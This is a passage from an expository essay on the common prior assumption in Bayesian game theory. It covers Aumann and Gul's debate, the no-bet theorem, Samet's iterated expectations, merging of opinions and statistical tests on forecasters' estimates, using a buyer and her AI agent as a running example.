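If Ann stands firm, she thinks Bob will yield with probability 0.8, and Bob thinks the same of Ann when he stands firm. Let x be the probability, under a common prior, that they clash because both stand firm. Then the probability that Ann stands firm and Bob yields must be 4x, and so must the probability of the reverse. These three outcomes have a total probability of 9x, which cannot exceed 1, so the probability of a clash is at most 1/9. With different priors, Ann and Bob could clash every time they meet, even if each of them satisfies Savage's axioms.

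Aumann presented equilibrium as a consequence of the Bayesian view of the world. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) replied that whether equilibrium follows depends on how one interprets the prior, and considered two readings.

On one reading, the prior is what the players believed at an actual earlier time, before they received their private information. But Bayesian theory does not require them to have held the same beliefs then, or to have known each other's. Players would also have had to assign probabilities to their own future choices, and such probabilities are hard to interpret. In the abstract of *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul calls this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian".

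On the other reading, there was no earlier time. The players just have their present beliefs about the game, about each other's beliefs, and so on. The priors are then, in Gul's words, "artifacts of a notational device". Gul and Eddie Dekel also argue in *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* that even good reasons for assuming that the players all know the model are not reasons for assuming that they have a prior over its states.

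Gul was right that present beliefs do not determine a prior. In Aumann's four-state example, agent A treats states 1 and 2 as equally likely on learning that the state is one of them, and likewise states 3 and 4. Every prior of the form

(w/2, w/2, (1 − w)/2, (1 − w)/2), with w between 0 and 1,

gives A these beliefs, because w cancels when A conditions. Agent B's beliefs fit every prior of the form (v/3, v/3, v/3, 1 − v).

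Still, the two families share exactly one prior, (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). If, on learning that the state is 1, 2 or 3, B instead thought state 1 twice as likely as state 2, no prior would fit both agents, since A thinks those states equally likely. So even without a prior stage, we can give the common prior assumption a definite meaning in terms of the agents' current beliefs. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, worked out characterisations of this kind in response to Gul and others.

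Aumann replied, also in 1998, that the prior stage can be hypothetical. Axiomatic arguments, he wrote, often depend on "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed". In his model, players receive information over time. He assumed that players with the same information have the same probabilities and that everyone updates by Bayes' rule, and from these conditions he proved that the players have a common prior. If they did once have different priors, he would attribute the difference to still earlier information and imagine a stage before that information arrived.

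The reply shows that the assumption does not depend on a historical event. But Savage's followers reject the first condition, and Hédoin calls the defence "merely formal and even tautological". Aumann added that there was no evidence, or even argument, that people could knowingly keep different priors. Hédoin finds this surprising because it is easy to find people who have the same information and disagree, for instance when betting on sports.

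Gul's objection therefore defeats the claim that Bayesian rationality alone yields a common prior, and with it Aumann's claim about equilibrium. It doesn't show that the assumption is meaningless or that sharing a prior is a mistake. Gul's first reading, which treats the prior stage as real, also fits some AI agents better than it fits people, because a developer can record a model's estimate before giving it any documents about a supplier. The buyer may still have no reason to start from the same number.

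### Whether shared evidence brings opinions together

Different priors would matter less if experience soon brought the parties' estimates together. Suppose everyone agrees that a good supplier delivers on time 80% of the time and a bad one 40%, independently on each occasion. The buyer thinks the supplier has a 0.5 chance of being good, and her agent thinks 0.01. An on-time delivery multiplies both parties' odds that the supplier is good by 2, and a late one multiplies them by 1/3. After 30 deliveries, 24 of them on time, the combined factor is about 23,000. The buyer's probability is now 0.99996 and the agent's is 0.996. The buyer's odds are still 99 times the agent's, as at the start, but their probabilities differ by less than 0.005.

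David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Suppose two agents watch the same sequence of observations, and the second gives positive probability to every event that the first does. Then the first agent is certain that their forecasts of the rest of the sequence will eventually merge. The condition is needed because if the second agent had given a good supplier a probability of zero, no number of deliveries would have persuaded it.

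The theorem puts no limit on how long merging takes. It also concerns forecasts of what the agents will later observe, and people often want to know about something they never observe directly. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz studied this case in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016). If agents are certain how signals relate to the hidden fact, they end up agreeing about it. But the paper showed that arbitrarily small doubts about that relation can leave them disagreeing forever.

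In a simplified case, the buyer and her agent both start with a probability of 0.5 that a supplier is honest, and both read the same endless stream of reviews. A review is accurate if it is positive about an honest supplier or negative about a dishonest one. The buyer is 97% sure that reviews are accurate 80% of the time, and gives a 1% chance each to rates of 70%, 30% and 20%. The agent is 97% sure that the rate is 70%, and gives a 1% chance each to 80%, 30% and 20%.

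Now suppose 80% of the reviews are positive. Either the supplier is honest and the reviews are 80% accurate, or the supplier is dishonest and they are 20% accurate. The buyer thought 80% accuracy was 97 times as likely as 20%, so she ends up with a probability of about 0.99 that the supplier is honest. The agent thought the two rates were equally likely, so its probability stays at 0.5.

Making the buyer and the agent surer of their favoured rates doesn't bring their estimates together. If we cut each 1% to one in a million, the agent still ends at 0.5 and the buyer gets even closer to 1. The buyer could have predicted this disagreement at the start, because she was almost certain that the reviews would convince her and leave the agent's estimate unchanged. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still holds, since both now expect 80% of future reviews to be positive, even though they still disagree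 about the supplier.

Whether small doubts about accuracy lead to lasting disagreement depends on how each agent compares explanations it thought very unlikely. Acemoglu and his colleagues found that, as the doubts shrink, disagreement persists if the agents' distributions over accuracy have thick tails but disappears if the tails are thin enough, as in a normal distribution.

So a long shared record should resolve a disagreement about delivery times, which both agents keep observing, much more reliably than one about honesty. If two agents still disagree after years of seeing the same evidence, they may have started with the same probability for the event but different views about what the evidence would mean.

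### Ambiguous words, errors and different rules for updating

Agents can also appear to have different priors because they understand the same words differently. In an example from Halpern and Kets, a car's paint reflects light at 400, 403 or 405 nanometres, and two people consider the three wavelengths equally likely. The first would call the car burgundy at 400 or 403, and the second at 403 or 405. The actual wavelength is 403, so both see a burgundy car. When asked whether the wavelength is below 404, the first gives a probability of 1 and the second gives 1/2. Their answers differ even though they share a prior, they made the same observation, and the question is unambiguous.

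The intended example is central banks, whose statements about a growing economy may mean different things to different traders. The same could happen to the buyer if her agent interprets "on time" in a shipping notice as allowing two days' grace.

Without ambiguity, people have equal posteriors if they all know that they have received the same message. Halpern and Kets prove that with ambiguity, people who receive the same message have equal posteriors only if it is common belief that they all received it, meaning that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on.

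In *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012), Halpern and Kets show that one can always redescribe a model with ambiguity and a common prior as one with different priors and no ambiguity. The reverse isn't always possible. In an example from their later paper, one player knows whether a statement is true, while two others don't and give it probabilities of 2/3 and 3/4. Both are sure that the statement is true exactly when the first player believes it. If they shared a prior and only understood the statement differently, they would still have to agree on how likely the first player is to believe it. They don't agree, so their priors must differ. Ambiguity therefore explains fewer disagreements than freely chosen priors do, which makes it a more informative explanation when it fits.

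Mistakes are harder to separate from priors. Halpern and Kets report that Adam Brandenburger, Eddie Dekel and John Geanakoplos showed in 1992 that models in which people start with different beliefs are equivalent to models in which they make errors in processing information. Suppose agent A in the four-state example learns that the state is 1 or 2 and wrongly concludes that state 1 has probability 0.8. A prior that made state 1 four times as likely as state 2 would have led to the same conclusion without any error. Both descriptions predict the same choices, but only an error would be a reason to correct A.

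People sometimes receive information to which they cannot apply Bayes' rule. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) considers a doctor who receives an AI-assisted assessment of a treatment. She might read that 80% of similar patients improved at least partly. To apply Bayes' rule, she would need to know how likely the system was to produce that statement in each possible case, and she usually has no idea.

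In their model, she treats the statement as a constraint and moves to the probability distribution closest to her prior that satisfies it. If she only has to raise the probability of some improvement to 0.8, every measure of closeness that the paper classes as Bayesian keeps the ratio between her probabilities of partial and complete improvement the same.

Other statements allow disagreement. Suppose two doctors share the prior in the table below and receive an assessment that complete improvement is at least twice as likely as partial improvement. One doctor measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over outcomes of new probability × log(new ÷ old). The other uses chi-squared divergence, the sum of (new − old)² ÷ old. Both measures belong to the Bayesian family.

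| | No improvement | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| After updating, Kullback–Leibler | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| After updating, chi-squared | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The doctors started from the same prior and read the same sentence, but one now thinks complete recovery is more than 1.5 times as likely as the other does. An outsider who saw only the last two rows could easily mistake this for a difference in priors.

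One could still model the recommendation as a signal by giving each doctor a prior over what the system would recommend in each case. But Dominiak and colleagues prove that essentially any way of updating counts as Bayesian if we can choose such priors freely. They also cite an experiment by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid in which people mostly kept their beliefs when a qualitative AI recommendation agreed with them, and changed them a good deal when it didn't. That is closer to treating advice as a constraint than to weighing it as a signal.

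### Equilibrium without a common prior

Game theorists can still analyze games with private information without assuming a common prior. The standard solution for these games is a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each type of each player does as well as it can, given its beliefs and the strategies of the others. The definition refers to each player's own beliefs and doesn't require that they come from a common prior.

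Game theorists had long known that equilibria of this kind exist without a common prior in games with finitely many states. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games Without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2025) extends the result to a wide class of games with infinitely many types. The extension requires a reference distribution under which the players' types are independent, and every player must assign probability zero to any event that has probability zero under that distribution. With finitely many types, such a distribution always exists.

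Their proof replaces the original game with one in which the reference distribution is the common prior. This works because probabilities and utilities trade off against each other, as described in the previous section. An agent that gives an event a probability of 0.8 makes the same choices as one that gives it 0.5 and has suitably rescaled payoffs. The proof rescales every player's payoffs in this way, so an equilibrium of the altered game is also an equilibrium of the original.

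The condition can fail when types come from a continuum. Suppose everyone knows that all players have exactly the same type, which could be any real number. Types are independent under the reference distribution, so an exact match has probability zero, but the players are certain that their types match. Kojevnikov and Song also cite a game with finitely many actions that has no Bayesian equilibrium when the model includes every possible hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs.

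These exceptions don't arise for a buyer, an AI agent and a supplier with a limited number of types. An analyst can give separately built AI agents different priors and still work out how they might play. But the analyst has to specify each agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about the others, whereas a common prior would have supplied them all at once.

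## What the agents' full beliefs reveal: bets and iterated expectations

Gul objected that the prior stage may never have taken place. Even where it did, an observer usually arrives later and finds only the agents' present beliefs. In the 1990s several game theorists worked out that an observer can learn a good deal from the agents' beliefs if the observer knows what each agent believes in every cell of its partition, including the cells it isn't in.

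An observer cannot tell from the agents' full beliefs which priors they started with. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example with five states. Player 1 has the cells {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and player 2 has {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. Player 1 starts with the prior (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4) and player 2 with 1/5 on every state. After conditioning, each treats the states in its own cell as equally likely, as if both had started with 1/5 on every state. The players began with different priors, but they will bet and trade like players who shared one. The observer's question is therefore whether a single prior could have produced everyone's beliefs.

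### The no-bet theorem

A bet specifies a payment to each agent in each state, and the payments in each state sum to zero. A bet is agreeable if, in every state, every agent expects to gain from it given what that agent knows in that state. By the no-bet theorem, the agents' beliefs in a model with finitely many states fit a common prior exactly when there is no agreeable bet.

The simplest failure has no private information in it. Suppose the buyer and her AI agent know all the same things about the supplier, and she puts on-time delivery at 0.5 while the agent puts it at 0.8. Let the agent receive 0.35 from her if the supplier is on time and pay her 0.65 if not. The expected gains are

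agent: 0.8 × 0.35 − 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.15

buyer: 0.5 × 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.15

With private information an agreeable bet is harder to find, because each agent must expect to gain whatever it has learned. Take the four-state example again, in which A has the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4} and B has {1, 2, 3} and {4}. A still treats the states in each cell as equally likely. But let B, on learning that the state is 1, 2 or 3, give these states 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. As noted earlier, no prior then fits both agents, and the following bet is agreeable:

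| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A receives | −4 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| B receives | 4 | −5 | −2 | 1 |

A expects to gain 1/2 in either cell. B expects to gain 1/4 in the large cell and is sure to gain 1 in state 4. Yet in states 1, 2 and 3 both agents give the event {1, 4} a probability of 1/2, so someone who compared only those estimates would think they agreed.

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose the agents share a prior. If A expects to gain in each of its cells, then A's average gain over all the cells under the prior is positive. The same goes for B. But the payments sum to zero in every state, so the two averages under the same prior must also sum to zero and can't both be positive.

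For the other half, we have to produce a bet whenever no common prior exists. Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, does this with geometry. Let a type now be the probability distribution an agent holds in one of its cells. Samet first observes that an agent's possible priors are exactly the weighted averages of its types. A's types are (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), so A's possible priors form the line segment between them. B's form another segment, and a common prior is a point where the segments meet.

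If the two sets of possible priors don't meet, a flat surface (a hyperplane) fits strictly between them. This means there is a list f, with one number per state, whose expected value is positive under every one of A's possible priors and negative under every one of B's. A bet can then pay f to A and −f to B. Each type of A is itself one of A's possible priors, the one that puts all the weight on a single cell, so A expects to gain no matter what it has learned. The same is true of B, so the bet is agreeable.

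With more than two agents, each pair may share a prior although the whole group does not. Suppose there are three states and three agents, each unable to tell two of the states apart. Ann cannot tell 1 from 2 and thinks 1 twice as likely. Bob cannot tell 2 from 3 and thinks 2 twice as likely. Carl cannot tell 3 from 1 and thinks 3 twice as likely. Ann and Bob could share the prior (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), and the other pairs have similar ones. But no prior can make state 1 likelier than 2, 2 likelier than 3 and 3 likelier than 1. No two of them can find an agreeable bet, but the three together can:

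| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann receives | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Bob receives | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Carl receives | −3 | 1 | 2 |

Each agent expects to gain 1/3 when unsure of the state and gains 1 for certain otherwise. Samet's proof covers such groups because he extends the separation argument to any number of convex sets. Anyone who checks AI agents for a common prior only in pairs could miss such a conflict.

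Several people found the theorem independently. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, recalls that he proved it in his 1991 thesis using Farkas' lemma, a result about when a system of linear inequalities has a solution. Yossi Feinberg proved it again in the mid-1990s, and Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle had implicitly shown the same equivalence in 1990. Morris writes that he "(foolishly) did not attach a lot of importance to this result at the time". He had read it as showing that people with different priors do not always trade, as the five-state example illustrates.

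The theorem also covers outsiders like the one who made a sure profit by trading tickets with the buyer and her agent. Lehrer and Samet (2014), in *Belief consistency and trade consistency*, show that such a profit is possible exactly when an agreeable bet exists. The outsider offers each agent its side of the bet, minus half the gain that agent expects, and keeps those halves.

Even if no bet attracts both parties in every state, they may have different priors about some states. Suppose the buyer and her agent both always know whether a supplier is domestic or foreign, and they share a prior about domestic suppliers but not about foreign ones. A prior that gives foreign suppliers zero probability is consistent with both their beliefs, so they have a common prior, and no bet attracts them both in every state. But they can still bet on foreign suppliers only. Morris's version of the theorem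 covers this case by requiring the common prior to give every type positive probability. It uses what Hellman and Pintér (2026), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, call an acceptable bet, from which nobody ever expects to lose and somebody sometimes expects to gain.

### From bets to trade

Economists knew one direction of the theorem first, as a result about markets. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) considered risk-averse traders whose holdings are Pareto optimal relative to their prior beliefs, meaning that no exchange could make one of them better off without making another worse off. They proved that these traders can never agree to any trade, even after receiving private information. When people agree to trade, it is common knowledge that each of them finds the trade acceptable. With a common prior, one can then average over everything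 they might have learned, as in the easy half of the no-bet theorem. A trade that they welcomed after getting their information would therefore have been an improvement before they got it, which is impossible because their holdings were already Pareto optimal.

Earlier results of this kind assumed that the traders were playing a Nash equilibrium. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* explains that Milgrom and Stokey instead assumed it is common knowledge that everyone prefers the proposed allocation.

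The no-bet theorem adds the converse, that agents who care only about expected payments have something to trade if they lack a common prior. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, proved a converse for risk-averse traders too. Risk aversion usually affects the size of the bet more than whether one exists. A cautious buyer might refuse to stake $350 against $650 but accept a bet of 35 cents against 65 cents.

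If an experimenter uses the theorem as a practical test by offering people bets, an accepted bet is weaker evidence of different priors than it seems. In the example, the buyer collects 0.65 if the supplier is late, which is when she needs money. She might accept the bet as insurance even if she agreed with her agent's estimate of 0.8. The theorem also concerns bets that both sides would accept in every state, but the experimenter observes their choices in only one.

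### Asking each agent what it expects the other to say

The absence of an agreeable bet guarantees that a common prior exists but doesn't identify it. Samet (1998), in *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors*, found a test that shows whether a common prior exists and, if so, identifies it. In his illustration, we ask Eve what return she expects on IBM stock. We then ask Adam what he expects Eve's answer to be, ask Eve what she expects Adam's answer to be, and so on. We also run the process starting with Adam. Unlike in the exchange of announcements described earlier, neither of them hears the other's answers or revises a belief.

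Samet proved that each sequence converges to a single number, which is common knowledge. A common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, this number does not depend on which agent we ask first. The number is then the quantity's expected value under that prior. The result assumes that each agent gives positive probability to every state in its cell, and that a chain of overlapping cells connects all the states.

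In the original four-state example, where B too treats the states in each cell as equally likely, the answers about the event {1, 4} run as follows if we start with B:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's estimate | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A's expectation of it | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B's expectation of that | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| A's expectation of that | 4/9 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 5/9 |
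| B's expectation of that | 13/27 | 13/27 | 13/27 | 5/9 |
| A's expectation of that | 13/27 | 13/27 | 14/27 | 14/27 |

A's two values start 1/3 apart. The gap shrinks to a third of its size each time, and both values converge to 1/2. If we start with A, we get 1/2 immediately, because A's estimate is 1/2 in every state. The prior (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) also gives the event a probability of 1/2.

The sequences converge because each answer is a weighted average of the previous ones, so the highest value can't rise and the lowest can't fall. Chains of cells connect all the states, so repeated averaging mixes the values until they are equal. Averaging within cells, with weights taken from a prior, leaves the overall average under that prior unchanged. If both agents use the same prior, no step changes that average, so the limit must equal the prior's expectation. Samet treats each agent's beliefs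 as the transition matrix of a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between states. The agent's possible priors are the distributions that the jumps leave unchanged.

When the buyer and her agent have no private information, the answers never change. The agent gives a probability of 0.8, the buyer knows this and so expects 0.8, the agent expects her to answer 0.8, and so on. If we start with the buyer, every answer is 0.5. The two limits differ, so there is no common prior.

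The altered four-state example, where B gives states 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, shows why the test has to cover every quantity. For the event {1, 4}, the answers converge to 0.5 if we start with A and to 0.6 if we start with B. For the event {3, 4}, they converge to 0.4 either way, although no prior fits both agents. Checking one quantity for each state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, is enough to cover them all. If the two limits match for every state, they are the probabilities that the common prior gives those states.

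The limit of iterated expectations is harder to interpret than a bet. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* quotes Klaus Nehring's complaint that at the limit it is "no longer transparent who does the expecting". The limit has a clear meaning only once we know that a common prior exists.

### Why a finite set of answers is never enough

A real questioner has to stop after a few rounds. In *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, Lipman (2003) proved that the answers up to that point will almost always be compatible with a common prior. Suppose A and B have no private information and assign probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 to an event. Lipman's construction makes copies of the states to replace this difference in priors with a difference in information.

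For two levels of beliefs, eight equally likely states are enough. The event is true in e₁ to e₄ and false in n₁ to n₄, and the cells are

A: {e₁, e₂, n₁}, {e₃, e₄, n₂}, {n₃, n₄}

B: {e₁, n₁, n₂}, {e₂, n₃, n₄}, {e₃, e₄}

Suppose the true state is e₁. A's probability for the event is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. A is certain that B's is 1/3, because B would give 1/3 in each of the three states A considers possible. Likewise, B is certain that A's is 2/3. So at e₁ the agents hold the same estimates as before, and the same beliefs about each other's estimates, although they now share a prior.

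The difference appears one level up. A considers e₂ possible. In e₂, B would consider n₃ and n₄ possible, and in those states A would give the event probability zero. So A isn't certain that B is certain that A's estimate is 2/3. If we ran Samet's test starting with A, the first two answers would be 2/3, as with the original agents, but the third would be 14/27. With 2ᴺ copies of each original state, Lipman matches the original beliefs up to level N, for any N.

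The agents need to give positive probability to the same states. If the buyer is certain that the supplier will be late and that her agent gives lateness zero probability, two levels of belief are enough to rule out a common prior.

Lipman applies this to trade. Suppose A owns an asset worth 1 if the event happens and 2 if it doesn't. A expects it to be worth 4/3 and B expects 5/3, so both gain, by their own estimates, if B buys it for 3/2. In the model with copies, A and B share a prior, but both still expect to gain, both know this, both know that they both know it, and so on up to level N. Lipman observes that two results economists already knew, that people may trade if they lack a common prior and that they may trade if they lack common knowledge, are the same result.

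This does not contradict the no-bet theorem, which takes the states and partitions as given. An observer can infer different priors from a single pair of differing estimates if they are sure that neither agent has private information, but otherwise they can always suppose that the agents have learned something more. So whether a disagreement reveals different priors depends heavily on how much the observer knows about what each agent could have learned. An operator who controls everything that two AI agents read can judge this better than someone who only questions them.

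### How far beliefs are from a common prior

Even with the states and partitions fixed, an exact common prior can be rare. In *How Common Are Common Priors?*, Hellman and Samet keep these fixed and vary the agents' beliefs. If the partitions are maximal, meaning that any finer information for any agent would break the model into unconnected parts, every combination of beliefs fits a common prior. Otherwise the combinations that fit are nowhere dense, which means that arbitrarily close to any combination there is a whole region of others that don't fit.

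For two agents, *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* shows how to tell the cases apart by counting. Common priors are common only if the agents' cells total one more than the number of states. The four-state example has four cells, one too few. If A could also tell state 1 from state 2, there would be five cells, and any beliefs would fit a common prior, including the beliefs of B that fitted none before. A would no longer be unsure between states 1 and 2, so A would have no view of their relative likelihood for B to contradict. Agents' beliefs may therefore fit a common prior only because their information leaves them few beliefs to compare.

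Lipman also shows that beliefs consistent with a common prior are dense, so some lie arbitrarily close to any given beliefs. This result relies on adding states and on counting two sets of beliefs as close if they agree up to a high level of beliefs about beliefs. Lipman himself has reservations about that notion of closeness.

If exact common priors are rare, it makes sense to ask how badly they fail. According to *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, Samet's two limits remain useful when they differ, because with two agents they always define a possible prior for each. In the altered four-state example these are

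A: (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2)

B: (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)

We get agent i's prior by taking the prior of the other agent, j, and redistributing the probability within each of i's cells according to i's beliefs. The same holds with i and j swapped. The two priors differ only on states 1 and 2, where the agents' beliefs conflict.

The gap between these priors limits how far the agents can knowingly disagree. Let ε be the difference between the two priors' expectations of some quantity. If both agents' actual expectations of the quantity are common knowledge, they differ by exactly ε. Even if they aren't, it can't be common knowledge that a particular agent's expectation exceeds the other's by more than ε. The value of ε is 0.1 for the event {1, 4}, zero for {3, 4}, and 0.3 for the buyer and her agent. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which ε is zero for every quantity.

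Hellman (2013), in *Almost common priors*, introduced prior distance, a measure for the whole model that limits bets. If the prior distance is δ, it can't be common knowledge that every agent expects to gain δ times the largest payment in the bet. In the buyer's case, a bet with payments of 0.35 and 0.65 gives her and her agent an expected gain of 0.15 each, which is 3/13 of the largest payment. No other bet gives both of them a larger fraction of its largest payment.

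Hellman also shows that the prior distance can only fall as agents receive more information, and he bounds the number of refinements after which a common prior exists. The bound depends only on how many cells the agents start with. These results don't show that information reconciles people's views. For example, if the agent alone learns whether the supplier will deliver, the buyer's prior of 0.5 immediately fits both of them, because the model no longer includes the agent's old 0.8.

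### Models with infinitely many states

The no-bet theorem can fail when there are infinitely many states. Feinberg showed this with an example that Hellman and Pintér later adapted. The states are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Anne's cells are {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … and Ben's are {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, …. Ben always treats the two states in his cell as equally likely. Anne does the same in her two-state cells, except those that begin with states 1, 5, 13, 29 and so on, where she thinks the lower state is twice as likely as the higher.

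Let us try to build a common prior. Give state 0 a weight of 1. Ben's beliefs require the same weight for state 1, and Anne's then require half as much for state 2. Continuing in this way, we get

| States | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 6 to 13 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 14 to 29 | 1/8 | 2 |

and so on without end. The weights add up to infinity, so we can't scale them to sum to 1, and there is no common prior.

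There is no agreeable bet either. Anne must gain in state 0, say by 1. Ben then expects a gain only if Anne pays more than 1 in state 1, and Anne in turn expects a gain only if she receives more than 2 in state 2. The stakes double again at each of Anne's exceptional cells and eventually exceed any limit, but the theorem allows only bets with bounded payments.

Dropping the limit on payments would not make bets a reliable test for different priors. If Anne thought the lower state twice as likely in all her two-state cells, the weights would be 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and so on. These add up to 4, so she and Ben would share a prior. But both would still accept a bet with stakes that keep doubling. Lehrer and Samet prove that such bets exist in a large class of models with common priors, so accepting one does not indicate that priors differ.

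There are two main ways to repair the theorem. Lehrer and Samet use approximate priors in models whose states can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. In their weakest version, distributions can come arbitrarily close to fitting every agent's beliefs if and only if no bet gives every agent an expected gain above some fixed positive amount in every state. Stricter conditions on bets correspond to stricter conditions on beliefs, and all the versions coincide when there are finitely many states. Hellman and Pintér, in *Charges and Bets*, instead widen the definition of a prior to include distributions that are only finitely additive, such as one that spreads probability evenly over all the whole numbers and gives each single number zero. With these priors, the equivalence holds in any infinite model if agreeable bets must offer gains bounded away from zero.

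In their 2026 paper, Hellman and Pintér question whether a shared prior is the right idea in infinite models. They take a continuum of copies of Anne and Ben's chain of states and compare two versions. In one, Anne has her exceptional cells, and in the other, she treats the two states in every cell as equally likely. Each version has exactly one prior that fits both players, and it is the same in both. This prior gives zero probability to any countable set of states.

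But the players have an acceptable bet in only one of the versions. In the version where Anne has no exceptional cells, she can receive 1 in the even-numbered states of one copy and pay 1 in the odd-numbered states. This bet is acceptable because she gains 1 in state 0 and both players expect to break even everywhere else. In the version where she has exceptional cells, the stakes would have to keep doubling, so no acceptable bet exists.

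Since the shared prior is identical in the two versions, it can't explain why Anne and Ben can bet in one and not in the other. Hellman and Pintér therefore propose speaking of "consistency of beliefs" instead of a common prior, and treating the prior stage as a derived part of the model. This gives Gul some support, but only in infinite models. With finitely many states, whenever no acceptable bet exists, some ordinary prior fits everyone and gives every type positive probability.

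## What a record of estimates and revisions reveals

To apply the no-bet theorem, an observer needs to know what each agent would believe in situations that never arose. Observers seldom know that, but they may have a record of the estimates the agents gave. Suppose the buyer and her AI agent have each estimated the chance of on-time delivery for several hundred orders, and someone has kept both estimates for every order.

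An observer can learn almost nothing about priors from a single entry in such a record. *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2022) cites a proof by Molavi that Bayesians with a common prior could have arrived at any one collection of estimates, however scattered, unless one person is certain of something another rules out. The observer can always suppose that the forecasters saw unusual evidence that day. But unusual evidence can't turn up most of the time, so a long record can rule out a common prior.

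Arieli and Babichenko's example has nine forecasters who share a prior of 1/2 and whose evidence always moves each of them to either 1/4 or 3/4. On a given day, any number of them may say 3/4. Over many days, though, the event should happen on three quarters of the days when a given forecaster says 3/4. So on days when the event happens, three quarters of the forecasters say 3/4 on average.

Now suppose the number of forecasters who say 3/4 is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 8, but is never 0 or 9. The event happens in half the cases. The average share who say 3/4 when it happens is highest if those are the cases in which 5, 6, 7 or 8 forecasters say 3/4. Even then the average is only 6.5/9, or 0.72, and a common prior requires 0.75, so no evidence could have produced this record from a common prior. If 0 and 9 also occurred as often as the other numbers, the highest possible average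 would be 7/9, or 0.78, and a common prior could explain the record.

### Averages over the same questions

The easiest test compares two forecasters' averages. An agent with prior P, whose evidence puts it in one of the cells C₁, C₂ and so on, has an average posterior for an event E of

P(C₁) × P(E | C₁) + P(C₂) × P(E | C₂) + … = P(E)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the cells, so a second agent with the same prior must have the same average, even if its evidence is quite different. Better evidence spreads an agent's estimates further apart without changing their average. In Aumann's four-state example, A always opens with 1/2, while B opens with 1/3 three quarters of the time and with 1 otherwise, which also averages 1/2.

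Suppose the buyer's estimates average 0.50 over 400 orders and her agent's average 0.62 over the same orders. To see whether chance could explain the gap, we subtract her estimate from the agent's for each order. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of 0.3 ÷ √400 = 0.015, and the gap of 0.12 is eight standard errors. With 25 orders, the same gap would be only two standard errors. This calculation treats the orders as independent, so if one storm delayed fifty of them, those fifty should count as far fewer than fifty independent orders.

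The choice of orders must not depend on what either forecaster saw. If the agent gives an estimate only after reading an encouraging shipping notice, its average estimate for those orders will probably be higher than the buyer's, even if the two share a prior.

This test doesn't use the outcomes at all, which makes it convenient when outcomes are slow to arrive. But it has a catch. The equation weights each cell by its prior probability, whereas the observer weights it by how often it actually came up. If the shared prior is wrong about those frequencies, the averages can differ. In the four-state example, let A and B both start with 1/4 on every state, and let state 4 turn up more often than they expect:

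| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual frequency | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.43 | |
| A's estimate of {1, 4} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| B's estimate of {1, 4} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.62 |

Averages of 0.50 and 0.62 rule out a prior that is both shared and correct, but they don't show which condition failed.

Outcomes help show which forecaster to correct. A calibrated forecaster's average estimate equals the share of cases in which the event happens, so if two forecasters' averages differ, at least one is miscalibrated. In the table, the event happens 62% of the time. B is calibrated, because the event happens in a third of the cases where B says 1/3. A is not, because A says 1/2 in states 3 and 4, where the event happens 69% of the time. Both started from the same mistaken prior, but only A's estimates are miscalibrated as a result.

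### The full condition

Two forecasters' estimates can have the same average even when the forecasters can't share a prior. Suppose that half the time the first says 0.8 and the second says 0.2, and the other half they swap numbers. Both average 0.5, but each could work out the other's estimate from their own, so their disagreement would be common knowledge. Aumann's theorem rules that out for people with a common prior.

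Philip Dawid, Morris DeGroot and Julia Mortera found the complete condition for two forecasters in 1995. Let x and y be the two estimates, and choose any set S of values for x and any set T of values for y. Write avg(x; S) for the average over all cases of a quantity that equals x when x is in S and 0 otherwise. Then a common prior can explain the joint distribution of x and y exactly when, for every choice of S and T,

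P(x in S, y not in T) ≥ avg(x; S) − avg(y; T) ≥ −P(x not in S, y in T)

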